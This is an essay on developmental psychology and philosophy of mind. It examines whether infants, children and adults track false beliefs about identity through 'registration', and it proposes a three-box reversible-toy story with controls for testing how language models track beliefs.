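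Entries about types are more useful. With an entry that places a two-piece penguin under the cover, Lucky could predict what Scott and Baillargeon's infants seem to have expected. Whether this would also help with the puppet depends on what counts as a type. If a thing's type depends on how it really is, the puppet always belongs to both the Charly type and the Samantha type, so both entries change every time the adult sees it. If its type depends on how it looks to the adult from where he sits, Lucky can record a Charly-looking thing behind the screen and a Samantha-looking thing off the stage, and she would then expect him to reach. But her table would now record how things appear to people, which Butterfill and Apperly designed encountering and registration to leave out.

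Even this wouldn't help with the balls, because they look the same. If Lucky keeps one location for balls in general, it will be "gone" whether or not the adult knows that there are two. If she can record several locations, she will have both "gone" and "behind the screen" in either case. The two conditions differ in whether the adult thinks that the ball that came out is the one that went in, and the table has no entry for that. The ball experiment is therefore the safer test, since someone could pass the puppet experiment by tracking appearances.

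### Theories of mind as programming languages

All of these limits follow from what Lucky cannot write down. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) generalize this idea in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. They propose treating each theory of mind as a small programming language. The language is the theory, and a program written in it is a model of a particular situation, such as two friends trying to meet. Their main example is memo, a language that cognitive scientists use to model how people reason about one another. It has statements for what someone chooses, knows, wants, observes and thinks.

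In their view, much of a theory's content lies in the programs its language excludes. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he has chosen. A careless programmer might write that she goes to whichever bar he is in, which would require her to know his choice. In memo, this program produces an error message. In WebPPL, a more general language, an equivalent program runs without an error and gives them a nearly 100% chance of meeting.

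To model a 3-year-old who can't represent false beliefs, Chandra and colleagues remove memo's statements for thinking and observing and call the result memo-junior. They try both languages on a well-known test in which a child learns that a candy box contains a pencil and has to say what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. In memo, a programmer can write that the friend thinks the box contains candy, and the model predicts that she will guess candy. In memo-junior, the closest statement available is that the friend knows what is in the box, so the model predicts that she will guess a pencil, as 3-year-olds do.

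The statement for knowing links the friend directly to the programmer's own record of what is in the box. The statement for thinking creates a separate model of the situation as the friend sees it, which can differ from the programmer's. Such a model could presumably contain two women where the programmer's contains one, as Mitch's case requires. Chandra and colleagues say that referential opacity is built into memo, although none of their examples involves a mistake about identity.

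Lucky's method falls between the two languages. She can predict where Sally will look, which is impossible in memo-junior, but she can't create a separate model of the world as Sally sees it. A language for her would have a statement that takes an agent, an object and a location. "Mitch registers Charly at Baltimore" and "Mitch registers Samantha at Baltimore" would then be the same statement, so no program could make one true and the other false. Chandra and colleagues suggest writing variants of memo for other primates and perhaps for AI systems, and a version for registration would be a natural addition.

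We can prove from a language's design that anyone who relied on it alone would make certain errors, but a child who makes those errors may have other languages too. Chandra and colleagues assume, for the sake of their example, that 3-year-olds fail because they can't represent false beliefs. They also mention evidence that a child may use two or three theories of mind on different tasks in a single day. They compare this to programmers who kept using Python 2 for 12 years after Python 3 came out, because their existing programs depended on it. A child might likewise use an older method on one identity task and a newer one on the next, so experimenters need to see the same error on many tasks before concluding that the child has only the simpler method.

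## Do infants, children and adults make the predicted errors?

If people sometimes track beliefs by registration, their quick, unprompted responses should be correct when someone has a false belief about where something is, but wrong when the false belief is about identity. This difference should disappear when the same people answer a question in words, because they can then use the slower system. Children should also begin to answer both kinds of question correctly at about the same age, around four.

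### The robot with two colours

Low and Watts (2013), in *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, looked for this mixture in sixteen 3-year-olds, sixteen 4-year-olds and 20 university students. Everyone watched short films while a camera recorded their eye movements. In each film, an actor stood behind a screen with two windows and a box beside each window. Just before the actor reached for something, both windows lit up and a beep sounded. After a few practice films, all participants looked to the correct side before the actor reached, so the experimenters could tell from their gaze where they expected the next reach.

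The location film came from an earlier experiment with 2-year-olds by Victoria Southgate and colleagues. A puppet puts a ball in the left-hand box. A telephone rings, the actor turns away to answer it, and the puppet moves the ball to the right-hand box. When the actor turns back, she should reach to the left. Lucky would expect this too, because the actor's entry for the ball is still "left".

The identity film is closer to Butterfill and Apperly's puppet experiment. The practice films have already shown that when there are two objects, this actor always reaches for the blue one.

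1. A toy robot dog, red on one side and blue on the other, travels from the left-hand box to the right-hand box. The viewer sees its red side and the actor sees its blue side.
2. In a recess that only the viewer can see into, the robot spins round, which reveals that it has both colours.
3. The robot travels back to the left-hand box, this time with its red side towards the actor.
4. The windows light up and the beep sounds.

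The actor has seen a blue robot go into the right-hand box and a red one come out. He has good reason to think the blue one is still there, so he should reach to the right. Lucky has only one entry for the actor and the robot, and it is now "left". Low and Watts recorded where participants looked in the next 1.75 seconds. Then they paused the film and asked which box the actor would look in and, to check memory, which box the robot was in.

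All three age groups looked to the correct place in the location film. Antilici (2018) reports in *Can Infants Reason About Beliefs?* that the vast majority of each group looked first towards the box that held the robot in the identity film. In their spoken answers, the 3-year-olds were wrong about both films, while the 4-year-olds and most of the adults were correct about both. Many adults therefore looked to the left in the identity film and, a moment later, said that the man would look on the right.

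As with the puppet, the error is evidence about registration only because the same people got the location film right. *Are There Signature Limits in Early Theory of Mind?* (Fizke, Butterfill and colleagues, 2017) reports that a 2014 study by Low, Drummond, Walmsley and Wang found the same split between where people looked and what they said.

### How things look to someone else

Two other findings with adults are often cited as evidence for the same limit, but they are less direct. Andrew Surtees, Butterfill and Apperly seated a cartoon figure across a table from the participant and put a digit on the table between them. A 6 to the participant was a 9 to the figure. Six-year-olds and adults were no slower to report what they saw themselves when the figure saw a different digit. In Samson and Apperly's experiment with discs, however, people were slower when the figure saw a different number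 of discs. The proposed explanation is that people automatically track what someone sees but not how it looks to them.

Antilici objects that this confuses two ways of representing an object differently. I can pick out one digit as "the digit on the table" or as "the digit in front of me", but seeing it as a 6 or as a 9 is a matter of which property I take it to have. If entries in Lucky's table may hold properties other than location, one could record that the figure registers this digit as a 9. Butterfill and Apperly allow such entries, and they need them to explain why infants seem to track beliefs about, for example, which toy rattles. With such entries, though, Lucky should be able to handle the 6 and the 9. I think Antilici is right, and that the digit experiment is poor evidence for a limit on identity. He explains the result by mental rotation, which takes working memory that a fast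 process may not be able to use. Surtees and colleagues found that people take longer to judge which digit a figure sees the further round the table the figure sits, which suggests that they do rotate the image.

The other finding comes from experiments on conversation. Suppose a candle on the table looks exactly like an apple, and only the listener knows that it's a candle. If the speaker asks for a candle, she can't mean that object. Low and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Mozuraitis and colleagues in 2015, in which adults nevertheless looked at the misleading object. The same listeners did take account of which objects the speaker could see. This case resembles Lois's mistake more than the digits do, because it depends on what the speaker would call the object. But the speaker lacks a fact about one object and doesn't take one object for two, so this isn't a test of identity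 either.

### The bunny that is also a carrot

The two-systems view also makes a prediction about what children say. The slow system represents beliefs as such, so a child who has it should understand mistakes about identity as soon as she understands mistakes about location. For a time, the evidence was against this. Several experimenters, including Apperly himself with Elizabeth Robinson in 1998, found that children could not handle different ways of thinking of one object until some years after they passed the standard false-belief task.

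Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues suspected that the older tests were difficult for irrelevant reasons. In 2015 they published a simpler one, which uses a soft toy carrot that becomes a bunny when turned inside out. The table shows the toy at each stage of the story.

| Event | Lucky's entry for the character and the toy | What the character thinks |
|---|---|---|
| The character watches the carrot go into box 1 | box 1 | the carrot is in box 1 |
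| She leaves, and someone takes the toy out, turns it into a bunny and puts it back in box 1 | box 1 | the carrot is in box 1 |
| She returns and watches the bunny move from box 1 to box 2 | box 2 | the carrot is in box 1 and the bunny is in box 2 |

The experimenter then asks the child where the character will look for the carrot. The correct answer is box 1, because the character doesn't know that the bunny is the carrot. Lucky would say box 2, and so would a child who answered from her own knowledge.

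Four-year-olds got this right. Children aged 4 to 6 did equally well on this task and on matched tasks about location, and those who passed one tended to pass the other. Rakoczy and colleagues also checked whether children were thinking of a carrot hidden inside a bunny, which would turn the task into one about location. They got comparable results with a single character who appeared both as Susi and as a doctor, where nothing is inside anything else.

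This result supports the claim that children acquire the concept of belief all at once, at about four. But defenders of early competence expect the same result, because they think children have the whole concept all along. The task also shares a weakness with the puppet experiment, since a child could pass by remembering the last place where the character saw something that looked like a carrot.

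### Toddlers who help

Fizke, Rakoczy, Butterfill and colleagues tested whether the limit seen in eye movements also appears in toddlers' actions. They adapted a 2009 experiment by David Buttelmann and colleagues, in which an adult struggles to open a box that used to hold her toy. When she had not seen the toy being moved to another box, most 18-month-olds fetched the toy from there. When she had seen the move, most helped her open the box, presumably because they inferred that she wanted something else from it.

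Their first experiment tested 67 children with a mean age of 31 months, each in one of four conditions. The children could help a puppet called Susi. In the two location conditions, an experimenter moved Susi's toy from box 1 to box 2, either while Susi was away or while she watched. In the two identity conditions, the experimenter turned the toy from a bunny into a carrot and put it back in box 1, again with Susi either away or watching. The experimenter then took the carrot out and placed it in plain view, about a metre from the box. In every condition, Susi next tried to open box 1, failed and looked disappointed.

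In the identity conditions, if Susi missed the change, a child who represents beliefs can work out that she still wants her bunny and hand her the carrot. If Susi saw the change, she knows that the bunny is out of the box, so the child should help her open the box. Lucky can't distinguish the two cases because Susi has just encountered the toy outside the box in both. Lucky therefore concludes that she registers the toy correctly and must want something else.

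The toddlers behaved like Lucky. In the location conditions, they helped differently depending on whether Susi had seen the move (p = .037). Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than 4% of such experiments. In the identity conditions, whether she had seen the change made no significant difference (p = .166), and most toddlers opened the box either way.

Children had to remember two appearances of Susi's toy in the identity conditions but only one in the location conditions, so Fizke and colleagues ran a second experiment with better-matched tasks. It included 137 children with a mean age of 26 months. An adult took one toy out of a box and kept searching inside. In the location conditions there had been two toys, and someone had hidden the other under a tissue. In the identity conditions there had only ever been one toy, which now looked different. The children again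 responded differently to informed and uninformed adults in the location conditions (p = .018), but the difference was not significant in the identity conditions (p = .207). Each comparison included 48 children who gave a clear response.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds in the summary. The tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values and push the first location result past the usual 5% threshold. Also, finding a significant difference in one pair of conditions but not in another doesn't establish that the effect differs between the pairs. When Fizke and colleagues compared the two false-belief conditions directly, they found a difference in the first experiment but not in the second (p = .379). In the second, they instead found a difference between the two conditions in which the adult was well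 informed (p = .049), which the two-systems view gives no reason to expect. They acknowledge that their findings are not particularly strong.

There is also more than one right way to help. A toddler who opens the box for Susi is helping her do what she is visibly trying to do, whatever he thinks she believes. In the identity conditions, the best help would be to show her that the carrot is the bunny, which may be too hard for a 2-year-old to work out. Fizke and colleagues think this difficulty is unlikely to explain the result, because just handing over the toy counted as success. They also cite an experiment by Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy with the same design but no reversible toys, in which children showed the same pattern.

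### Infants who seem to succeed

Other experimenters report that infants do track mistakes about identity. The best-known case is Scott and Baillargeon's two-penguin experiment. One objection is that infants could solve the task by thinking about types of toy, and this also applies to some later experiments.

In 2015 Rose Scott, Joshua Richman and Baillargeon showed 17-month-olds a thief who wanted a rattling toy. While its owner was away, the thief took it and left a silent toy in its place. Infants looked longer when the silent toy looked different from the stolen one than when the two looked alike. Scott and colleagues concluded that the infants took the thief to be trying to give the owner a false belief that the substitute was her own toy. If they are right, 17-month-olds can attribute something as sophisticated as an intention about another person's belief about identity.

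Low and colleagues point out that the thief would also have to be very inept. He could have taken a rattling toy from a closed box that held at least three. Instead he tried a deception that the owner would discover as soon as she shook the toy, and that would leave him as the only suspect. Low and colleagues add that the conditions differed in ways unrelated to the thief's mind, such as how often toys of a given appearance had rattled.

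Frances Buttelmann and colleagues also reported in 2015 that infants succeed on an identity task that measures helping. Fizke and colleagues make two complaints about this experiment and the ones by Scott and her colleagues. Each experiment relies on a single scenario, which allows simpler explanations of the results. And nobody had given the scenarios to older children or adults as a spoken test, so it isn't known whether even adults see the mistake that the infants supposedly see. Fizke and colleagues mention unpublished data suggesting that adults don't interpret the penguin scenes as Scott and Baillargeon assumed. I find this the most useful of the replies because it is easy to check. If adults watching the penguins don't expect the agent to make the mistake, the infants' long looks need another explanation.

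The strongest challenge comes from Kampis and Kovács's *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* (2022). Earlier work had shown that 14-month-olds search a box for longer when they think it still contains something. Kampis and Kovács asked whether they also search for longer when someone else thinks so. In their first experiment, with 96 infants, an adult and an infant watched objects go into a box. A second adult then removed, added or exchanged an object while the first adult was either present or out of the room. The infant always knew what was in the box. Infants searched on average 0.9 seconds longer when the first adult would think an object remained.

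The second experiment used reversible toys like Rakoczy's. An adult put a toy in the box. Someone turned it into another toy, while the adult either watched or was away, and put it back. The adult then took out the toy in its new form. If she had missed the change, she should think that there were two toys and that one was still inside. In Lucky's entry, the toy would be out of the box in both cases, so an infant who used Lucky's method should search equally long in both.

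Kampis and Kovács expected only infants who could follow the change themselves to succeed, and they tested this ability separately. Of the 64 infants, half passed this test. Those 32 searched 1.3 seconds longer when the adult would think a toy remained (p = .024), while the other 32 showed no reliable difference. On this evidence, some 14-month-olds track a mistake about identity, which would mean that they were not relying on registration alone.

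Butterfill's point that the subject must understand the identity justifies leaving out the infants who failed, but the result depends entirely on excluding them. Over all 64 infants, the average difference was under half a second, too small to distinguish from zero given how much infants vary. Kampis and Kovács devised the pass mark for this study, and the difference between the two groups narrowly missed significance (p = .052).

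They also acknowledge that their findings don't show how the infants did it. Southgate has proposed that young infants may form stronger memories of what fits another person's perspective than of what fits their own, without attributing anything to the other person. Such an infant would be influenced by the adult's belief without having a concept of belief. Alternatively, the infants might have kept track of how things last looked to the adult, as in the puppet experiment.

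### How well the effects replicate

The contrast between location and identity is only as reliable as people's success with location. This is a serious worry because Low and Watts took their location film from Southgate's experiment, and many later studies have failed to reproduce results of that kind.

Kampis and Kovács reported in 2022 that several groups had replicated infant findings, either directly or with modified designs, but that a growing number had failed to, and the debate was continuing. Laboratories had started to organise joint studies with much larger samples than any one of them could test. Most of the experiments in this section are small by comparison, typically with sixteen children in an age group or condition, so a few unusual toddlers can change the result.

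Some effects have held up better than others. Both of Fizke and colleagues' experiments reproduced the general finding about helping and location, but only with the one-tailed tests. In the adult version of Kovács's experiment, an onlooker's belief affects how fast people spot a ball. Phillips and colleagues argued that this effect came from the timing of a button that participants had to press to show they were paying attention. El Kaddouri and colleagues then matched the timing across conditions and still found the effect.

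It is also unclear whether the indirect tests measure the same thing. Four-year-olds who pass one spoken false-belief task tend to pass the others, but Yott and Poulin-Dubois found no such pattern among indirect tasks given to infants. Fizke and colleagues therefore doubt that indirect and spoken tests draw on the same understanding of belief. Another possibility is that the indirect tests are too noisy for their results to correlate, in which case we could learn little from either the infants' failures with identity or their successes.

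### Is identity only harder?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who thinks that infants already have the concept of belief, argues that the pattern in the robot films, if real, arises because the identity film is more demanding. Viewers see the red side of the robot as it first crosses the stage, so at first they think the actor is watching a red robot. When it spins, they have to remember the first crossing, mentally rotate the robot and work out that the actor saw blue. They have to do all this before the beep or in the second or two after it.

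Low and colleagues replied with a modified film in which the robot showed both colours before it moved, so viewers had no earlier judgement to revise. Adults still looked at the wrong box but gave the right answer when asked. This answers the objection about revision, but it doesn't fully answer the one about mental rotation, because viewers still have to work out what the actor can see on the far side of the robot.

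A second reply is that if mistakes about identity were harder to understand, people should also give worse spoken answers about them. They don't, either in Low and Watts's films or with Rakoczy's bunny. This would be decisive if people had as long to look as to speak, but participants had 1.75 seconds to look and could take their time answering. Extra steps might therefore disrupt their looking without affecting their spoken answers.

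Antilici accepts that people have two systems, but argues that both represent beliefs. On his view, the fast one can't use working memory, so it fails whenever a task requires mental rotation. He notes that the infants who seem to succeed with identity mostly saw an agent confuse two things that look alike, which requires no mental rotation. His account explains both the robot films and the penguins, which the two-systems view does not easily do.

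Rakoczy's reversible toys are a difficulty for this explanation. A child who watches the bunny become a carrot doesn't need to imagine what anything looks like from the other side, so Fizke and colleagues' toddlers should have passed, but they seem not to have. Kampis and Kovács's infants, who were about a year younger, saw the same sort of toy, and half of them apparently passed. Kampis and Kovács suggest that search time, which can vary by fractions of a second, is a more sensitive measure than a choice between two ways of helping, and that some of the toddlers had not themselves understood that the toy was two things. An experiment that used both measures with the same children would help a great deal.

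### The processing-load account

Defenders of early competence have extended their explanation of why 3-year-olds fail the spoken test to false-belief tasks in general, and call the extended version the processing-load account. They cite an experiment in which Setoh and colleagues simplified the spoken task by removing the apple from the scene and giving children practice at answering "where" questions. Two-and-a-half-year-olds then chose the right container more often than chance.

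If processing demands matter in general, making an indirect task harder should make children fail it. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds’ Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* (Scott and Roby, 2015) tested this on 56 three-year-olds, who heard a story with a picture book. Mia puts a cookie, a present for her grandmother, in a bag, and a friend moves it to a box while she is away. Mia then runs in to fetch it because her family is leaving. The last page shows two people in hooded coats, one carrying the bag and the other the box, and the child hears that Mia is carrying the present. Half of the children also heard that Mia grabbed the cookie and ran out of the door, which made it clearer that she had not looked inside.

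With the extra sentence, children looked longer at the person with the bag (2.2 seconds against 1.6), as expected if they took account of Mia's false belief. Without it, they looked at the two pictures about equally. In this harder version, the quarter of children with the best language skills looked about a second and a half longer at the bag, and the quarter with the weakest looked longer at the box by about as much.

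Scott and Roby conclude that processing demands can hide an understanding of belief even when nobody asks the child a question. They may be right, but the harder story could also be understood in two ways. Mia could have looked for the cookie and taken the box, and children who looked at the box may have understood the story that way. If so, their looking would reflect how they understood a sentence rather than difficulty in following a belief.

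In an experiment by Dana Schneider and colleagues, adults watching films tended to look at an empty box when an actor falsely believed that it held a ball. The tendency disappeared when the adults also had to listen to a stream of letters. So even tracking a false belief about location takes some mental resources, which counts against the view that the fast system is effortless.

Low and colleagues concede that parts of the fast system may make some demands on working memory. They deny that processing demands explain children's failures as a whole, noting that 3-year-olds don't find the spoken task any easier when they no longer have to select a response. The concession still matters for the identity question, because if extra demands can remove successful looking in a simple location task, they might also explain failure in an identity task. To rule this out, one would have to show that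 the location task is at least as demanding as the identity task.

### Systems that cooperate

In *From Two Systems to a Multi-Systems Architecture for Mindreading*, Christensen and Michael agree that several systems contribute, but they doubt that the fast one works on its own from a few fixed principles, because infants seem too flexible for that. Senju and colleagues had 18-month-olds try on a blindfold that was either opaque or secretly transparent. The infants then watched an adult wear the same blindfold while a toy moved, and they expected her to be mistaken about where it was only if the blindfold they had tried was opaque. Southgate and colleagues had an adult put two toys in two boxes and leave, after which someone swapped the toys. When she came back, she pointed to one box and said that it held a "sefo". Asked to fetch the sefo, most 17-month-olds went to the other box, which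 now held the toy she had in mind.

Christensen and Michael argue that registration faces the usual objection to behaviour rules, which is that a system of fixed rules would need a new one for every such twist. They propose that infants instead build a model of each situation from what they know about its causes, using several systems that exchange information. They also argue that an observer can't tell that Sally is after the toy rather than the box without considering both what she has registered and what she wants, but Butterfill and Apperly's conjecture about the observer's planning system deals only with what she has registered.

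Low and colleagues allow that the two systems may exchange information as a child develops, and claim only that the systems stay fairly distinct. The results with the robot films give this view some support. The adults evidently could work out that the man would reach to the right, since they said so, but this did not guide their eyes in time. Christensen and Michael predict that what people know will influence fast responses, but it had little effect, at least in those films.

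They could answer that few people have ever seen a two-coloured robot. People interpret familiar situations quickly and strange ones slowly, so on this view the error would fade with experience of such objects. On the two-systems view, experience should improve what people say but leave the error in their first looks, so the difference between the two views can be tested.

Some evidence from adults suggests that quick responses can track more than registrations. Lages and Scheel (2016), in *Logistic Mixed Models to Investigate Implicit and Explicit Belief Tracking*, showed 45 adults animated card games in which one player secretly chose a suit to collect and the other had to guess it. The guesser therefore had a true or false belief about the opponent's goal, a kind of belief that registrations can't capture. Both the participants' predictions and their first glances at the cards tracked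 this belief. But participants knew the study was about taking perspectives, had already made predictions in earlier rounds, and earned money for correct ones, so their first glances may well have reflected a conclusion they had reached slowly.

### Telling a harder task from a separate system

If people make errors in identity tasks only because those tasks are harder, the errors should become rarer when people have more time, better memories or more practice, and should also appear in location tasks of equal difficulty. If the errors come from a separate system that uses registrations, adults should keep making them in their quick responses however easy the task is, even while giving the correct answer in words. The modified robot film is a partial test of this because it removed only one of the task's demands.

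The kind of error also matters, because someone who can't cope with a task may guess or fall back on the object's real location. In Low and Watts's films, the robot really was in the box that registration picks out, so people who used registration and people who gave up on working out what the actor thought would have looked at the same place. A third box would separate the two groups. For example, the actor could see the robot's blue side go into box 1 and then its red side go from there to box 2. He leaves, the robot moves to box 3, and he comes back wanting the blue robot. People using registration would look at box 2, while people falling back on the real location would look at box 3.

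| What guides the response | Where it points |
|---|---|
| The actor's belief that there are two robots | box 1 |
| The place where he last encountered the robot | box 2 |
| Where the robot really is | box 3 |

If adults mostly looked first at box 2 but named box 1, it would be hard to argue that the task had overwhelmed them. If their first looks were scattered, or went mostly to box 3, that explanation would be much more plausible. The same viewers would need to pass an equally long story about location, with as many moves to remember, and the experimenters would need to vary the time allowed before the signal. They would also need far more than sixteen participants per group, because small studies in this field have often failed to replicate.

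## What errors would a shortcut produce in a system that learned from text?

Lucky is wrong about Mitch because her entry is about the woman herself, whatever anyone calls her. A language model has only the text, in which "Charly" and "Samantha" are different words, and a shortcut it learned from reading may well track the words rather than the woman. Its errors would then differ from Lucky's, and a test designed to detect Lucky's errors could miss them.

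This follows from Butterfill and Apperly's definition of registration, although they don't discuss language models. Their predictions concern infants, animals and hurried adults, who see the objects. It is an open question whether a reader's records are about the things in a story or the words for them.

### A record that follows names

Suppose a reader keeps a table for each character, as Lucky does, but with one row for each name or description instead of one for each object. When Sally sees the toy go into the basket, the reader writes "basket" in Sally's row for "the toy". When something appears under a new name, the reader starts a new row. This name-based record stores what an agent last learned under each name or description, regardless of whether two names refer to the same thing.

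The name-based record passes the Sally-Anne task, where the toy has only one name. It also handles cases that Lucky gets wrong. Lois has one row for "Superman" and another for "Clark Kent", so a reader using this method expects her to wait on the roof for Superman and ignore Clark at the next desk. An infant watching the puppet could use a similar shortcut by remembering how things last looked to the adult.

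A name-based record fails when the character knows that two names refer to the same person. Once Lois has found out that Clark Kent is Superman, she can look for Superman at the next desk, but a reader who keeps separate rows for her beliefs about Clark and Superman will still expect her to look on the roof. Chandra and colleagues work out a child's errors from the statements that a programming language lacks, and the same approach works here. Lucky's table cannot record how Lois thinks of the man, while the name-based record cannot record that there is only one man.

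*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) examines whether language models' internal representations reflect the difference between "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" and the same sentence about Clark Kent. In its example, Lois doesn't know that they are the same man. To detect whether a model records beliefs by name, a test also needs a case where she does know.

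### The carrot and the three boxes

The difference is easy to work out with Rakoczy's reversible toy. As with the robot, adding a third box makes the toy's real location different from the other answers.

1. Ruth watches Tom put a toy carrot in Box 1, and then she leaves the room.
2. While she is out, Tom takes the carrot from Box 1, turns it inside out, which makes it a bunny, and puts it back.
3. Ruth returns and watches Tom move the bunny from Box 1 to Box 2. She can't see into Box 1.
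4. Ruth leaves again, and Tom moves the toy to Box 3.
5. Ruth comes back and wants the carrot. Where will she look?

The two methods record Ruth's experience as follows.

| Event | Registration: the toy | Name-based record: "the carrot" | Name-based record: "the bunny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carrot goes into Box 1 while Ruth watches | Box 1 | Box 1 | no entry |
| The toy becomes a bunny while Ruth is out | Box 1 | Box 1 | no entry |
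| The bunny moves to Box 2 while Ruth watches | Box 2 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
| The toy moves to Box 3 while Ruth is out | Box 2 | Box 1 | Box 2 |

If Ruth doesn't know that the carrot and the bunny are one toy, she will think the carrot is still in Box 1. Now suppose she does know, because she has turned the toy inside out herself, and she also knows it is the only toy in the room. When she sees the bunny come out of Box 1, she'll realise that someone has transformed the carrot, and she'll look for it in Box 2. Neither table records whether Ruth knows this, so each gives the same answer in both cases.

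| What guides the answer | Ruth is unaware that the toys are one | Ruth is aware of it | Score with equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's belief | Box 1 | Box 2 | 100% |
| Registration | Box 2 | Box 2 | 50% |
| Name-based record | Box 1 | Box 1 | 50% |
| Where the toy really is | Box 3 | Box 3 | 0% |

The question is about the carrot because Ruth's belief, registration and the name-based record would all give Box 2 for the bunny, whether or not she knew about the toy. Asking about the bunny is still a useful check that a subject has followed the story.

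### The same score with opposite errors

Registration gets every story with an unaware Ruth wrong, and the name-based record gets every story with an aware Ruth wrong, so each scores 50% when the two kinds of story are equally common. If a share *u* of the stories have an unaware Ruth, the name-based record scores *u* and registration scores 1 − *u*. With nine unaware stories for every aware one, a reader who ignored what Ruth knows about the toy could score 90%.

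Intermediate scores have the same problem. Suppose one model answers from Ruth's belief half the time and from a name-based record the other half. It gets all the unaware stories and half of the aware ones right, and scores 75%. A model that answers from belief half the time and from registration the other half also scores 75%, but it gets all the aware stories and half of the unaware ones right. The total score doesn't distinguish the two models.

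The aware condition is therefore necessary. Rakoczy's original story, in which the character never knows about the toy, can reveal that a child is using registration, but a reader with a name-based record always passes it. The control already appears in Butterfill and Apperly's puppet experiment, where an adult knows that there is one puppet, and in Fizke and colleagues' conditions in which Susi watched the toy change. With a language model, the control guards against a different shortcut.

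One could also give credit only when the subject gets both an unaware story and its aware twin right. Either shortcut alone would then score zero. FANToM, a test of whether models can keep track of what each person in a conversation knows, has a similar rule. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) explains that a model must answer every question of a given type about a story correctly to get credit for that type. But a model that switched between the two shortcuts at random would still get a quarter of the pairs right, and one that picked among three boxes at random would get one in nine. Reporting how often a model chose each box in each condition is better, since the wrong answers help to identify the method it used.

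*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) explains why a model's method matters as well as its number of right answers. The paper distinguishes whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it arrives at them by the same computations. A program could answer multiplication problems by looking them up in a list and adding to the list each problem it missed. Its answers would increasingly match a person's, but it would never have learned to multiply. Hu and her colleagues think much of the disagreement about models comes from confusing matching answers with matching computations. Researchers who report success mostly show that answers match, while critics use altered stories to argue that the computations differ.

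In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues recommend looking at patterns of error in animals and machines as well as at their successes, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, object that the usual tests do not check whether a language model has a causal model of how mental states lead to behaviour, which is what theory of mind is supposed to consist of.

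The carrot story tests whether a model's answer changes when only the character's knowledge of the identity changes. Matching human computations is not quite the right target. If the two-systems view is correct, people themselves use registrations when they are hurried, so a model could match a human computation without representing beliefs. It could also represent beliefs as such by a computation that no person uses.

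### When the reader merges the names

A writer may call the same object "the toy", "it" and "Ruth's present", and a reader who treated each name as a separate object would lose track of the plot. Any system that understands stories must therefore treat some names as referring to the same thing.

A reader might merge two rows when it learns that their names refer to the same object. When the story describes the carrot turning into the bunny, Ruth's rows for "the carrot" and "the bunny" become one row, which changes to Box 2 when she sees the bunny move. The reader then gives the answers that registration predicts in both conditions, although its table began as a record of names. The same pattern in a model would therefore show that the model treats the two names as one when it predicts what Ruth will do, but not whether its records were about objects from the start.

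This suggests another test, in which some versions of the story could state outright that the bunny is the carrot and others could leave the reader to infer it from someone turning the toy inside out. Ruth learns nothing from this difference in wording, so a reader who represents her belief should keep choosing Box 1 when she is unaware. A reader who merges the two names when the text makes clear that they refer to the same toy should shift from Box 1 to Box 2 as the hints become stronger.

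A more careful reader could record, for each character, which names that character takes to refer to the same thing. It would merge Ruth's rows only if Ruth knew about the toy, and so would answer correctly in both conditions. The carrot story can't distinguish this method from representing beliefs as such. But the reader would now be tracking how Ruth thinks of the toy, which neither shortcut does. Finding out whether it lacked anything else would require questions about other things that beliefs can do. For example, Ruth might believe in a toy that doesn't exist, or infer from an empty box that someone has taken the carrot.

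### When two things look like one

The opposite mistake, taking two things for one, has a different effect on the shortcuts. Ruth puts her ball in Box 1 and leaves. While she is out, Tom puts a spare ball that looks exactly the same on the table. Ruth returns, assumes the ball on the table is hers, and watches Tom put it in Box 2. She leaves again, and Tom moves her own ball from Box 1 to Box 3. When Ruth wants her ball, she will look in Box 2.

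Registration gives Box 1 as the answer, because that is where Ruth last encountered her own ball. A name-based record gives the same answer, because the last thing Ruth learned about "her ball", as the story uses the phrase, is that it went into Box 1. In the control version, Ruth watches Tom fetch the spare, so she knows that hers is still in Box 1 and looks there. Both shortcuts therefore predict where she looks in the control version but not in the original.

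This story can't distinguish registration from the name-based record, but it can detect the use of either. It works only because the story uses different names for the two balls. If it called each of them "the ball", a name-based record would have a single row and would give Box 2 whether or not Ruth knew about the spare. So the control is still necessary, and experimenters need to work out what a name-based record predicts from each story's exact wording.

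### Stories the model has read before

The stories of Sally and Anne and of Lois and Superman appear in many texts, often with the correct answer explained. A model trained on those texts may recognise the type of story and give the usual answer. De Haan and colleagues found that models sometimes identified a story as a classic false-belief test while reasoning about it. In one case, Anthropic's model Claude did this with a story the researchers had altered so that the standard answer was wrong.

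Writing new stories solves only part of this problem. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how, for a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks by hand, so that models could not have memorised them. But a new story can have the same plot as an old one, and for mistakes about identity, the old plot also favours one shortcut. The textbook examples are about people who don't know that two names refer to one thing, because those cases make the philosophical point. A model that had learned from them that one name can't replace another in a belief report might apply this to everyone, even a Lois who knows that Clark Kent is Superman. It would then make the same errors as the name-based record, and it might make them more reliably if its training data included more philosophy.

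Hu and colleagues also warn about a problem they call "training away". When the public can use a model only over the internet, its developers may keep updating it with the examples it failed on. The model then improves on those examples in the same way as the list of multiplications does. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models released in a fixed form, which can't change after the test becomes known.

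A model can also get the right answer from ordinary expectations about where things are kept. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and someone moves it to the bedroom. A model could say that she will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. The carrot story therefore uses plain numbered boxes instead of a vegetable basket and a hutch.

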